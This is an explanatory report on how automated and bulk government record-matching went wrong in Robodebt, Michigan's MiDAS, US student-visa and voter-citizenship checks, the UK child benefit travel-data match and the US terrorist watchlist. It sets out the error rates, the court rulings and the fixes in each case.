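The system held the same facts about the first two people: A$26,000 in annual pay, 13 fortnights on benefit and no reported income. One was honest and the other had hidden A$26,000, but the formula had to give both the same debt. No refinement of the formula could have distinguished them, because an annual total doesn't show when each person earned the money. If the employer had given exact dates of work, averaging the pay over the 13 fortnights worked would have produced a debt only for the person who hid income.

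The formula gives the right result for people with steady earnings, whether or not they are honest. But few people on benefits have steady earnings, since people often claim because they have lost work or can't get enough of it. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the data for the later public inquiry, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many were also on benefits for only part of the year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that students are especially exposed to the error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

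### The case for the scheme

Some recipients really had been overpaid, and the government had a duty to look after public money. The department had been matching its records with the tax office's for years, but it could not follow up most mismatches. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that, according to an internal email of November 2014, 260,000 people had mismatches for the 2013–14 financial year and there were staff for about 30,000 reviews. An automated process would reach the rest and also spare employers and recipients some paperwork. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

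Officials also argued that averaging was a last resort, for people who had not supplied better information when given the chance. Some of the debts were sound. According to Murphy, about 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the later class action had debts that rested largely on payslips, bank statements and similar evidence rather than on averaging.

The savings estimate had a weak basis, though. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. In its overview, which appears in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the commission pointed out that a mismatch need not mean an overpayment. Officers had also already reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for each year, and had probably recovered most of the money there was to find.

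The department's own modelling could have misled it. When staff applied averaging to mismatches from 2010–11, 94% of cases produced an overpayment. The rate could have been that high because the method detected real overpayments, or because it created false debts for people with irregular work. Someone would have had to get the payslips for a sample of those cases to find out which.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

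Under the old system, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Staff sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that the figure was about right.

Robodebt removed most of this work. Recipients now had to disprove the averaged figure, for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. It tested the scheme in stages but did not properly evaluate one stage before starting the next. The last part of a limited release covered about 1,000 people, and from September 2016 the system sent 20,000 letters a week, about 50 times the old rate of review.

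In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's conclusion that, on those results, 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The actual share was higher than that, as the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

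Many of them had probably never seen the letter. The department wrote to old postal addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. It left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Others logged in and confirmed the annual total because it was correct, with no warning that the system would spread it over the year.

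The recipient's reply had become the only check on the averaged income figure that did not depend on the tax office's annual total. The system treated no reply as agreement, so most people's figures never got this check.

Staff could not reliably correct the automated results. In early 2017 a whistleblower inside the department complained that officers were not allowed to compare the automated result with evidence the person or employer had supplied earlier. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation of some of them.

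### What the lawyers had said

Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had considered the proposal to average income. On 7 November 2014 its policy staff called the proposal flawed, because the law assessed income fortnightly and a debt calculated by averaging could be too high or too low. On 18 December its lawyers added that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

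A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, the draft for Cabinet said no change was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would assess income the same way as before. According to the Royal Commission, nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that the plan itself had changed.

Newspapers published many reports of wrong debts in December 2016 and January 2017, and Australia's federal Ombudsman opened an inquiry that January. The Department of Social Services gave him a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and told him, untruthfully, that the scheme had since been adjusted to address the concerns raised in it. In April he reported that the system followed its business rules and raised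 accurate debts based on the available information. This kind of inspection can detect departures from a rule, but not whether the rule itself is wrong. Ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

In August 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

How much of this was deliberate is still partly in dispute. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services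 in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister. It referred neither official for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

### Winning an appeal without stopping the formula

Recipients who managed to appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, but the scheme continued. In the Netherlands, by contrast, appeals failed because the highest court had endorsed the harsh rule.

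The department followed the tribunal's order in each case, which usually meant getting other evidence and recalculating that one debt. It did not appeal, so no court had to rule on averaging, and it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

The tribunal members had found that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and that finding applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone. If each of the 29 debts had been wrong for its own reason, the decisions would have revealed little about the other hundred thousand or so. Because the reason was shared, even one such decision was a reason to stop and get a ruling. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) said that agencies should bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, that the tribunal's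 successor should publish those decisions, and that agencies should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

Two court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady income. On 19 November, a minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. On 27 November, the government consented to a declaration in the second case, Amato, that the debt was invalid.

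### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020, the government promised to repay the roughly A$751 million it had recovered from about 381,000 people and to cancel the unpaid debts. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower totals. The average demand was for about A$4,100.

The government had no lawful basis for the debts it raised against the 433,000 people, but some of them probably did owe something, so they should not all be counted as false positives. The government argued in court that several of the lead applicants owed money. Nobody seems to have checked all the cases against payslips, so the number who owed nothing is unknown.

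In June 2021, the court approved a A$112 million settlement of the class action. After the Royal Commission, two members of the class tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The government agreed in 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Beach (2026) approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses, and the last payments should arrive by July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

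### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan had made a similar mistake slightly earlier. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS, which could issue a fraud finding and a penalty without a human decision. The usual trigger seems to have been a mismatch between claimants' reports and their employers' quarterly wage records. In 72% of the reversed fraud findings in one batch, the agency had averaged the quarterly wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

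Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that 93% of the findings under review were wrong. That percentage covers only the 22,427 cases the state had reviewed by then, of which 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It is often applied to all the flags.

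The completed review covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The State of Michigan reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. It reversed about 44,000 findings in all and refunded US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). These figures imply that it reversed roughly 44% of the findings in which staff had taken some part. Staff involvement may have halved the error rate, although staff may also have received a different mix of cases. A reversal meant that the fraud finding was wrong, but some of these people may still have been overpaid by accident.

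Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Only the state's own review of its files reached the remaining 93%.

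## Bulk matching of government records: student visas, voter rolls and child benefit

Robodebt went wrong because it used a faulty formula to interpret the difference between two sets of records. Record matching can also go wrong without a formula, if one database is incomplete or out of date and officials treat the result as a fact about the person. This happened to foreign students and voters in the United States, and to parents receiving child benefit in Britain.

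| Group | Records compared | What a hit showed | What officials inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign students in the US | Student records and a police index | Some past contact with the police | The student was a criminal |
| US voters | Voter rolls and federal citizenship records | No confirmation of citizenship | The voter might not be a citizen |
| UK child benefit claimants | Benefit records and airline passenger data | A journey out and none back within 12 weeks | The parent might have emigrated |

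Typing mistakes in a database tend to cause errors in both directions. If airline staff mistype some travel dates, some trips will look too long and others too short. But a missing return flight can only make a trip look longer, and it does so for everyone who comes home by a route the database doesn't cover. Likewise, an entry from before someone became a citizen can only make a citizen look foreign. People in the same position therefore all get the same wrong result.

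### Arrest records and student visas

American schools use a federal database, the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), to check that foreign students follow the terms of their visas. In mid-March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began comparing about 1.3 million student records with the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's index of police and criminal records. Officials informally called this the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. The comparison produced about 16,000 hits, which staff narrowed to about 6,400 by discarding false matches, according to an American Institute of Physics report on testimony by Andre Watson, a senior DHS official. Watson testified in late April in Patel v. Lyons, a lawsuit over the termination of students' SEVIS records.

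About 60% of the initial hits were eliminated early. This is unsurprising, since many of 1.3 million people will share a name with someone in a police file. Terrorist watchlists have the same problem.

Watson said that 10 to 20 people had run the names. According to KION, a California television station, the only individual review was to verify that the person in the police index was also the person in SEVIS. Twenty people dividing the 16,000 hits equally over three weeks would have had about nine minutes for each, which is enough to compare birth dates but rarely enough to find out from a court how a case ended.

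The identity check may well have worked, but officials then wrongly treated any police record as evidence that the student was a criminal. Many of the hits were for traffic offences, or for cases that the police or the courts had later dropped, according to WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*. Others were for arrests that never led to a charge. The errors clustered among students with minor or abandoned cases, and a more careful identity check would not have helped them.

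DHS sent about 3,000 names to the State Department, which oversees visas and told DHS to terminate those students' SEVIS records. DHS terminated thousands of records in all. The regulation lists three grounds for ending a student's status, and an old arrest is not among them: the revocation of a waiver, a private bill in Congress, and a published notice citing national security, diplomatic or public safety reasons. Officials cited the programme's general power to maintain its records, and argued that terminating a SEVIS record did not in itself end a student's lawful status. But schools rely on the database to check whether students are keeping to the visa rules, so a student with a terminated record could hardly continue as before.

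Immigration lawyers had suspected a database search before Watson confirmed it. At least 100 students sued within a few weeks, KION reported. On 25 April 2025, before Watson testified, government lawyers told the courts that DHS would reactivate the records while it wrote a new policy. "They got tired of losing," said Kuck, an immigration lawyer quoted by WBHM. DHS could restore thousands of records together because it had ended them all for the same kind of reason. Some of the 6,400 students presumably had serious convictions, but nobody seems to have published how many, so the share of false positives is unknown.

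### Voters with an old citizenship entry

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements service (SAVE) dates from 1986, when Congress wanted benefit offices to be able to check noncitizens' immigration status. Officials generally looked up one person at a time by immigration number, and the system ordinarily could not confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States. In 2025 DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, let states submit whole voter rolls, and dropped the fees. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) reports that 101 election offices in 29 states had registered to use it for voter checks by October 2026.

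*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a D.C. Circuit order in a case about whether the expanded system is lawful, describes how a check works. A state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. The Social Security Administration reports which of these match its records and whether it lists the person as a citizen. If SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, DHS tells the election office to ask the voter for proof.

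Many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens. The Social Security Administration does not require them to report a later naturalisation, because it would not necessarily affect their benefits, so its records can list them as noncitizens for the rest of their lives. One Virginia voter in the case tried and failed to correct their record before the November 2025 elections. The agency had warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but might not be current for other uses.

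DHS's own files probably correct most of these entries. The country has more than 20 million naturalised citizens, and if every outdated entry had led to a flag, states would presumably have seen far more flags than they did. But DHS has never recorded some people's citizenship. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the part of DHS that runs SAVE, gave two common examples, according to The Washington Times (2026): people who were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of it, and children who arrived as permanent residents and later became citizens automatically through a parent.

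By September 2026 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to figures the government gave the Supreme Court (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, studied four jurisdictions with detailed data and found that at least one in five of the people flagged were citizens. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) gives the share as 22%. This is a share of the people flagged, although some accounts make it sound like a share of all voters.

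If the 22% rate held everywhere, SAVE would have flagged about 6,300 citizens, or one in every 10,000 voters checked. That error rate is low overall, but nearly all the errors would affect citizens born abroad.

### What the Texas counties found

In the autumn of 2025, Texas checked its roll of more than 18 million voters and sent counties a list of 2,724 potential noncitizens. Counties then wrote to these voters asking for documents (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Reporters asked 24 counties about the results, and officials who replied had found at least 33 citizens on the list, according to The Texas Tribune. Later reporting raised the number to at least 87, in 29 counties. In Duval County, all three flagged voters were citizens.

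These are minimum figures, because a county learns that a voter is a citizen only if the voter replies or another record shows it. The state had told clerks to remove people who did not respond, but, as with the unanswered Robodebt letters, the lack of a reply was not evidence that the match was correct.

The state already had better evidence about the citizenship of some flagged voters. At least 218 had registered through the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies of the documents. The Secretary of State's office did not check its list against those copies before sending it out. It later did, and told counties to reinstate the voters whose citizenship the copies confirmed, The Texas Tribune reported. Some of the 218 may still be noncitizens, since licensing staff could have registered them by mistake. One county's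 election official questioned the department's procedures as well as SAVE.

Texas had made a similar mistake in 2019, when its Secretary of State announced that 95,000 registered voters were potential noncitizens and that more than half of them had voted. Many were naturalised citizens whom outdated data still showed as foreign, and the state settled the resulting lawsuit, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The data came from driving licence records, which can predate the holder's citizenship. Within days of the announcement, counties had posted letters to more than 1,000 people. The Texas Tribune reported that one voter had two weeks to prove her citizenship, but her naturalisation certificate was at her parents' home, more than five hours away.

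The 2025 list was about one thirty-fifth as long as the earlier one, so it must have contained far fewer citizens. The newer match was an improvement, but officials again acted before checking a source they already had.

### The defence of SAVE and the position after the midterms

The government's lawyers argued that without the expanded SAVE, states would find it harder to detect ineligible voters and the public would have less confidence in elections. The system does find some ineligible voters. An April 2026 audit in Utah identified 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones among more than 2 million voter records, according to Friedman and Orey. But when so few registered voters are noncitizens, even a few outdated entries can account for a large share of the flags.

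US Citizenship and Immigration Services also reported a "high accuracy" rate to Congress. As The Washington Times explains, this rate applies to the manual checks that staff make after SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen. The groups that sued, led by the League of Women Voters, objected that the government had not published an error rate for the bulk checks.

In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system, finding among other things that it broke privacy law. The appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, but on 25 September the Supreme Court temporarily let DHS use the system again. Federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election, but it still permits inquiries about individuals. Five weeks before the November midterms, the search for noncitizens had not led to enough removals to affect the results, according to News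 From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

In a study published on 7 December, after the midterms, the Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only check on citizenship but is useful as a first screen. The Texas checks support this, provided the next step is to check other records. A letter demanding proof leaves that work to the voter, who has no way of knowing which database is out of date.

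### Child benefit and the missing return journey

Britain pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, broadly on condition that they live in the country. After a parent claims for a newborn, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16. A parent who moves abroad can therefore keep receiving the money for years. HMRC originally estimated that this cost £10 million to £30 million a year, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

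To find these parents, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office. The Home Office compared them with passenger information that airlines submit before departure, and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office had no border data on people leaving the country, and its data-sharing system did not include people entering it. Until late 2025, the comparison covered only flights. A claimant with a recorded journey out and no recorded journey back therefore looked the same as one who had emigrated.

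Several ordinary kinds of trip could produce this pattern:

- A family flew abroad from Northern Ireland, flew home to Dublin and drove across the land border, where there are no UK passport checks.
- A Belfast family took a cheap holiday in England by way of Dublin Airport. The flight back to Dublin looked like a departure from the UK.
- Someone flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.
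- Someone cancelled a trip shortly before leaving, after the airline had already sent the passenger's details.

The same gaps could also cause the match to miss real emigrants. A parent who drove from Belfast to Dublin and moved abroad from there, for example, would leave no departure record. The direction of the error depends on whether the departure or the return is unrecorded, and it is the same for everyone who takes that route.

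### From the pilot to 23,794 suspensions

HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that flagged people were still working in Britain, and removed 527 people this way. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspended those claimants' payments, and found 61% of them ineligible. In its other child benefit enquiries, HMRC usually found about 50% ineligible, so the pilot looked like a success.

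When the full rollout began in August 2025, the payroll check came at the end of the process instead of the start. Managers had moved it because the experienced staff were not available in time and they thought the check too complicated for the temporary replacements. The Home Office match also covered absences over the previous five years, up from 12 months in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change, and did not notice it at first because the share of claimants matched stayed about the same. The longer period made HMRC more likely to pursue parents over an absence that had ended before their child was born.

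By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The table gives the National Audit Office's comparison of the outcomes as of April 2026. The percentages do not all add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
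| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 59% of the suspensions affected people whom HMRC later accepted as eligible or cleared through payroll records. HMRC thinks the share was higher than in the pilot because it had started to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which could have let some ineligible claimants through. But the figure could also be too low, because HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply, and some of them may have been living in Britain all along.

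Restoring the payroll check at the start would have prevented only part of the harm. It would have spared the 5,327 people it cleared, but HMRC would still have suspended 18,467 claimants, of whom 8,829 (48%) proved eligible. Even in the pilot, 39% of the people whose payments stopped were entitled to them. HMRC had used the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims to justify suspending payments before asking any questions.

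### The cluster in Northern Ireland

The pilot had also shown a high error rate in Northern Ireland, where only 28 of the 129 families it flagged had really left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. The rollout targeted about 800 claimants in Northern Ireland, around 90% of them wrongly, according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

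The Northern Irish cases made up only about 3% of the suspensions, so they raised the national error rate by roughly one percentage point. Someone who saw only the national figure could not have noticed that the match was almost useless in Northern Ireland. HMRC later found that Northern Irish claimants who travelled to places other than Ireland broke the rules about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK, which suggests that the travel route caused the cluster of errors.

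HMRC argued that the programme concentrated on people with an identified risk, and that eligible claimants would face only a small administrative burden. It saw the alternative as asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time. It also stressed that staff, not an automated system, decided on each suspension. The programme found 9,010 ineligible claimants, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million.

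The burden was substantial for many of the others. Travellers to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and HMRC believes these travellers were the majority. One Belfast mother had to supply hospital records, letters from her child's school and three months of bank statements. Her payments had already stopped because the Home Office had no record of her return over the land border.

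### How HMRC found and reversed the errors

HMRC's clearest internal warning was the rise in telephone calls from claimants in the programme, from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. HMRC also tracked complaints about child benefit as a whole, which did not increase, perhaps because people whose income has just stopped phone before they write a complaint. Meanwhile The Detail, a Belfast news site, had reported on the families who used Dublin Airport, and members of parliament took up the cases. HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week.

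It stopped at the end of the month. Staff then ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. HMRC apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and accepted confirmation by phone. By the end of December it had closed 93% of the cases in which it found the claimant eligible. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

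HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records first and gives parents at least a month to respond before suspending payments. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the match. There are no UK passport checks at the Irish land border, and so no records to add, so HMRC excluded Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland.

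## The US terrorist watchlist and no-fly list

Many agencies rely on the American terrorist watchlist, so one mistaken entry can affect a person at both airports and embassies, and one loose rule for matching names can link thousands of travellers to someone else's entry. Both have happened, and secrecy about the list has delayed public knowledge of the mistakes.

### How a person gets on the list

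To add someone to the watchlist, an official, usually an FBI agent or an intelligence analyst, writes a nomination. Nominations for international terrorism generally pass through the National Counterterrorism Center, while only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center, an FBI-run office called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, accepts or rejects each nomination.

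The general standard is reasonable suspicion, which is weaker than the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The official must point to specific facts that make it reasonable to suspect that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been, or intends to be. The executive branch wrote this standard for itself, and from 2004 to 2007 each agency followed its own version. GAO describes the parts of the list and what they mean for Americans and permanent residents:

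| Part of the list | Who is in it | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and also pose a threat of violent terrorism, for example against an aircraft | They cannot board flights to, from or over the US |
| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further, secret criteria | Extra airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | The same |
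| Other known or suspected terrorists | Everyone else who meets the standard | Permanent residents may be refused entry or citizenship |
| Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to a known or suspected terrorist | Loss of fast-track airport screening, closer immigration checks |

A suspect's relative could be in the last group without having done anything suspicious.

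Airport security receives the No Fly and Selectee lists. Consular officers search the watchlist when someone applies for a visa, and local police search it when they look up a driver at a traffic stop. Agencies also consult it for passports, security clearances and gun purchases.

Estimates of the watchlist's size conflict. The oversight board counted a little over a million people, but CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* gave about twice that number in December 2023. The higher figure might be a count of records, since one person can have several under different spellings. GAO had to leave the number of Americans on the list out of its 2025 report because agencies considered it sensitive.

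In 2025 the government also widened what counts as terrorism. It designated several drug cartels and gangs, including MS-13 and Tren de Aragua, as foreign terrorist organisations, which made their suspected members eligible for the list. By October officials had added more than 35,000 known or suspected terrorists to the list, according to Daily Fly's *More Than 6,500 Suspected Terrorists Blocked from Entering U.S. This Year*. That figure presumably includes more than gang members. If officials judge gang membership from weak signs such as tattoos or acquaintances, they will misjudge many people at once.

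### Ibrahim and the form filled in backwards

Rahinah Ibrahim was a Malaysian architect working on a doctorate at Stanford University when the FBI put her on the No Fly List by mistake. The ruling in her lawsuit, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014), gives an unusually detailed public account of how an entry moves between databases. At trial, the government conceded that she was not a threat to national security and had never been a threat to aviation.

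In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form to nominate Rahinah Ibrahim for terrorist watchlists. He wanted her on the Selectee List, in the State Department's visa database and on the lists shared with Canada and Australia, but not on the No Fly List. The form asked which lists she should *not* be on. Kelley ticked the four he wanted and left the No Fly List blank. As a result, she was left off those four and added to the No Fly List and a border-inspection database.

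A month later he interviewed her about her research, her husband and a conference she planned to attend in Hawaii. He also asked about Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist organisation. Its name resembles that of Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association, but the court did not find that he had confused the two groups.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her in a cell for about two hours. The screening centre then decided that she did not belong on the No Fly List, and she flew to Hawaii the next day.

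The centre had corrected one list. Her name stayed in the central database, and over the next five years officials kept changing her status:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | She comes off the No Fly List but is still on the Selectee List and in the visa database |
| 31 January 2005 | The State Department revokes her student visa |
| December 2005 | She comes off the Selectee List; around the same time, officials add her to the lists shared with Canada and Australia |
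| September 2006 | The government removes her from the central database |
| March 2007 | She is back in the central database |
| May 2007 | The government removes her again |
| October 2009 | Officials relist her under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard and send the entry to the visa and border databases |
| December 2009 | A consular officer refuses her a visa and writes "(Terrorist)" on the letter |

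Nobody explained at the trial why officials had added her to the Canadian and Australian lists or relisted her in 2007.

The wrongly ticked boxes on the form certainly caused Ibrahim's arrest, but they may not explain everything else in the table. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, says in its summary that the error spread through other databases and led to the loss of her visa. The judge, William Alsup, did not attribute that loss to the error. He had read classified information, separate from Kelley's nomination, that would justify the visa refusals of 2009 and 2013 if accurate. Some legal grounds for refusing a visa don't require the applicant to be dangerous. For example, one covers the spouses and children of people who are barred. Alsup found it reasonable of Ibrahim to suspect that her later troubles went back to the form, "whether true or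 not".

Kelley learned of his mistake at a deposition in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it. Whoever corrected the No Fly List in January 2005 had apparently never told him.

Alsup ordered the government to search the central database, the classified database behind it and every list they fed, and to delete the 2004 designations or mark them as wrong. He required officials to describe under oath what they had done to each list, because deleting an entry from the central database did not automatically delete the copies that other agencies held. The government also had to tell Ibrahim that she had been off the No Fly List since 2005.

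Her elder daughter, Raihan Mustafa Kamal, a US citizen born in Seattle, was due to testify in the case in December 2013 but could not board her flight from Kuala Lumpur. The central database listed her in a category for foreigners who might be inadmissible, which cannot apply to a citizen. Border officials noticed within six minutes that she seemed to be American. But the airline's passenger data did not show her citizenship, so they still sent the airline an email headed "possible no board request". They corrected her record the next day.

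In Ibrahim's case, many systems misclassified one person. The mistake on the form is not evidence that the FBI had misfiled anyone else, but the court's findings also describe a shortcut that affected other visa holders.

### A stack of visas

The day after the arrest, a State Department official emailed a colleague about a stack of visas awaiting revocation, including Ibrahim's. The only basis for revoking them was that their holders were in the FBI's terrorism file, and the papers contained "virtually no derogatory information". To find out why the FBI was interested in each person, the official would have had to phone each case agent, and agents called back slowly or not at all. The department therefore decided to revoke the visas, treating the opening of an investigation as a sufficient sign that someone might be ineligible.

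An agent opens an investigation because there is something to find out. Under the department's shortcut, people whom the FBI would later clear lost their visas along with any real suspects. An official explained in February that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa. She never got one. (The government drew a similar inference from police records when it terminated foreign students' records in 2025.)

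### Why false matches cluster on certain names

Many of the travellers the watchlist delays are not on it but have names similar to those of people who are. Screeners sent the Terrorist Screening Center tens of thousands of possible matches between December 2003 and January 2006, and a 2006 GAO report found that half were misidentifications.

These errors are very unevenly spread. Suppose a list has eleven names. Ten are rare, each shared with one innocent traveller, while the eleventh is shared with 10,000. A system that matches on names alone will wrongly stop 10,010 people, nearly all of them because of one entry. An auditor who tested one entry at random would probably pick a rare name and conclude that the system worked well.

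Transliteration adds to the problem because there is no single agreed way to write Arabic names in Latin letters, so one man may be Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed on different documents. A system that requires identical spelling will miss him, so designers usually let similar spellings count as a match. The government keeps its matching rules secret, but Soundex, a century-old indexing method, shows how such rules can produce false matches. It keeps the first letter of a name, turns the later consonants into numbers and ignores the vowels. All three spellings become M530, and so does Monty. Loosening a rule mostly adds false matches among people whose names come from the same languages as the suspects' names, because those names are the most similar.

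Dates of birth greatly reduce false matches. If the 10,000 people with the common name were born on days spread evenly over 60 years, on average fewer than one of them would share the suspect's exact date of birth. If the entry gives only a year, about 167 would still match. But officials have recorded 1 January as the birthday of many refugees from countries where few families register births, so even a full date of birth may not distinguish a refugee with a common name from a suspect.

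Airlines used to do the matching, often with little more than a name. Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because a suspect had used the alias "T. Kennedy". From 2009 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, took over the matching and collected each passenger's full name, birth date and sex. The TSA also keeps a Cleared List of people it has confused with someone else, and border officers can create an override for a traveller they have misidentified. Both measures help only the individual traveller, so the next person with the same name has to go through the same trouble before being cleared.

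### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The US Treasury publishes a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold a service that checked consumers against this list using only their first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report showed him as a possible match, so his wife bought the car instead.

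In 2010 an appeals court had already upheld a verdict against TransUnion for linking another customer, Sandra Cortez, to a much younger woman on the Treasury's list. Justice Clarence Thomas later observed that after that verdict the company still did not compare birth dates or middle initials, and that its main change was to call people "potential" matches. The Cortez verdict, like the Australian tribunal decisions on income averaging, resolved one case without ending the use of the rule.

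Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had carried such an alert during seven months of 2011. TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only those 1,853 could seek damages over the careless matching. The majority reasoned that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because no business had seen their alerts.

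The Court distinguished the 1,853 people from the rest to decide who could sue in federal court, not to assess the software. The distinction does not reflect how the error arose, because the same rule had produced all 8,185 alerts. The main difference was that a business had requested the 1,853 people's reports that year.

### What the audits found

The published audits that give error rates for the watchlist are old. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the main results of the Justice Department's audit of September 2007:

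| What was checked | Result |
|---|---|
| A sample of 105 records | 38% had errors or inconsistencies that the centre's own quality checks had missed |
| The whole No Fly List, July 2006 to January 2007 | The government decided to cut it from 71,872 records to 34,230 |
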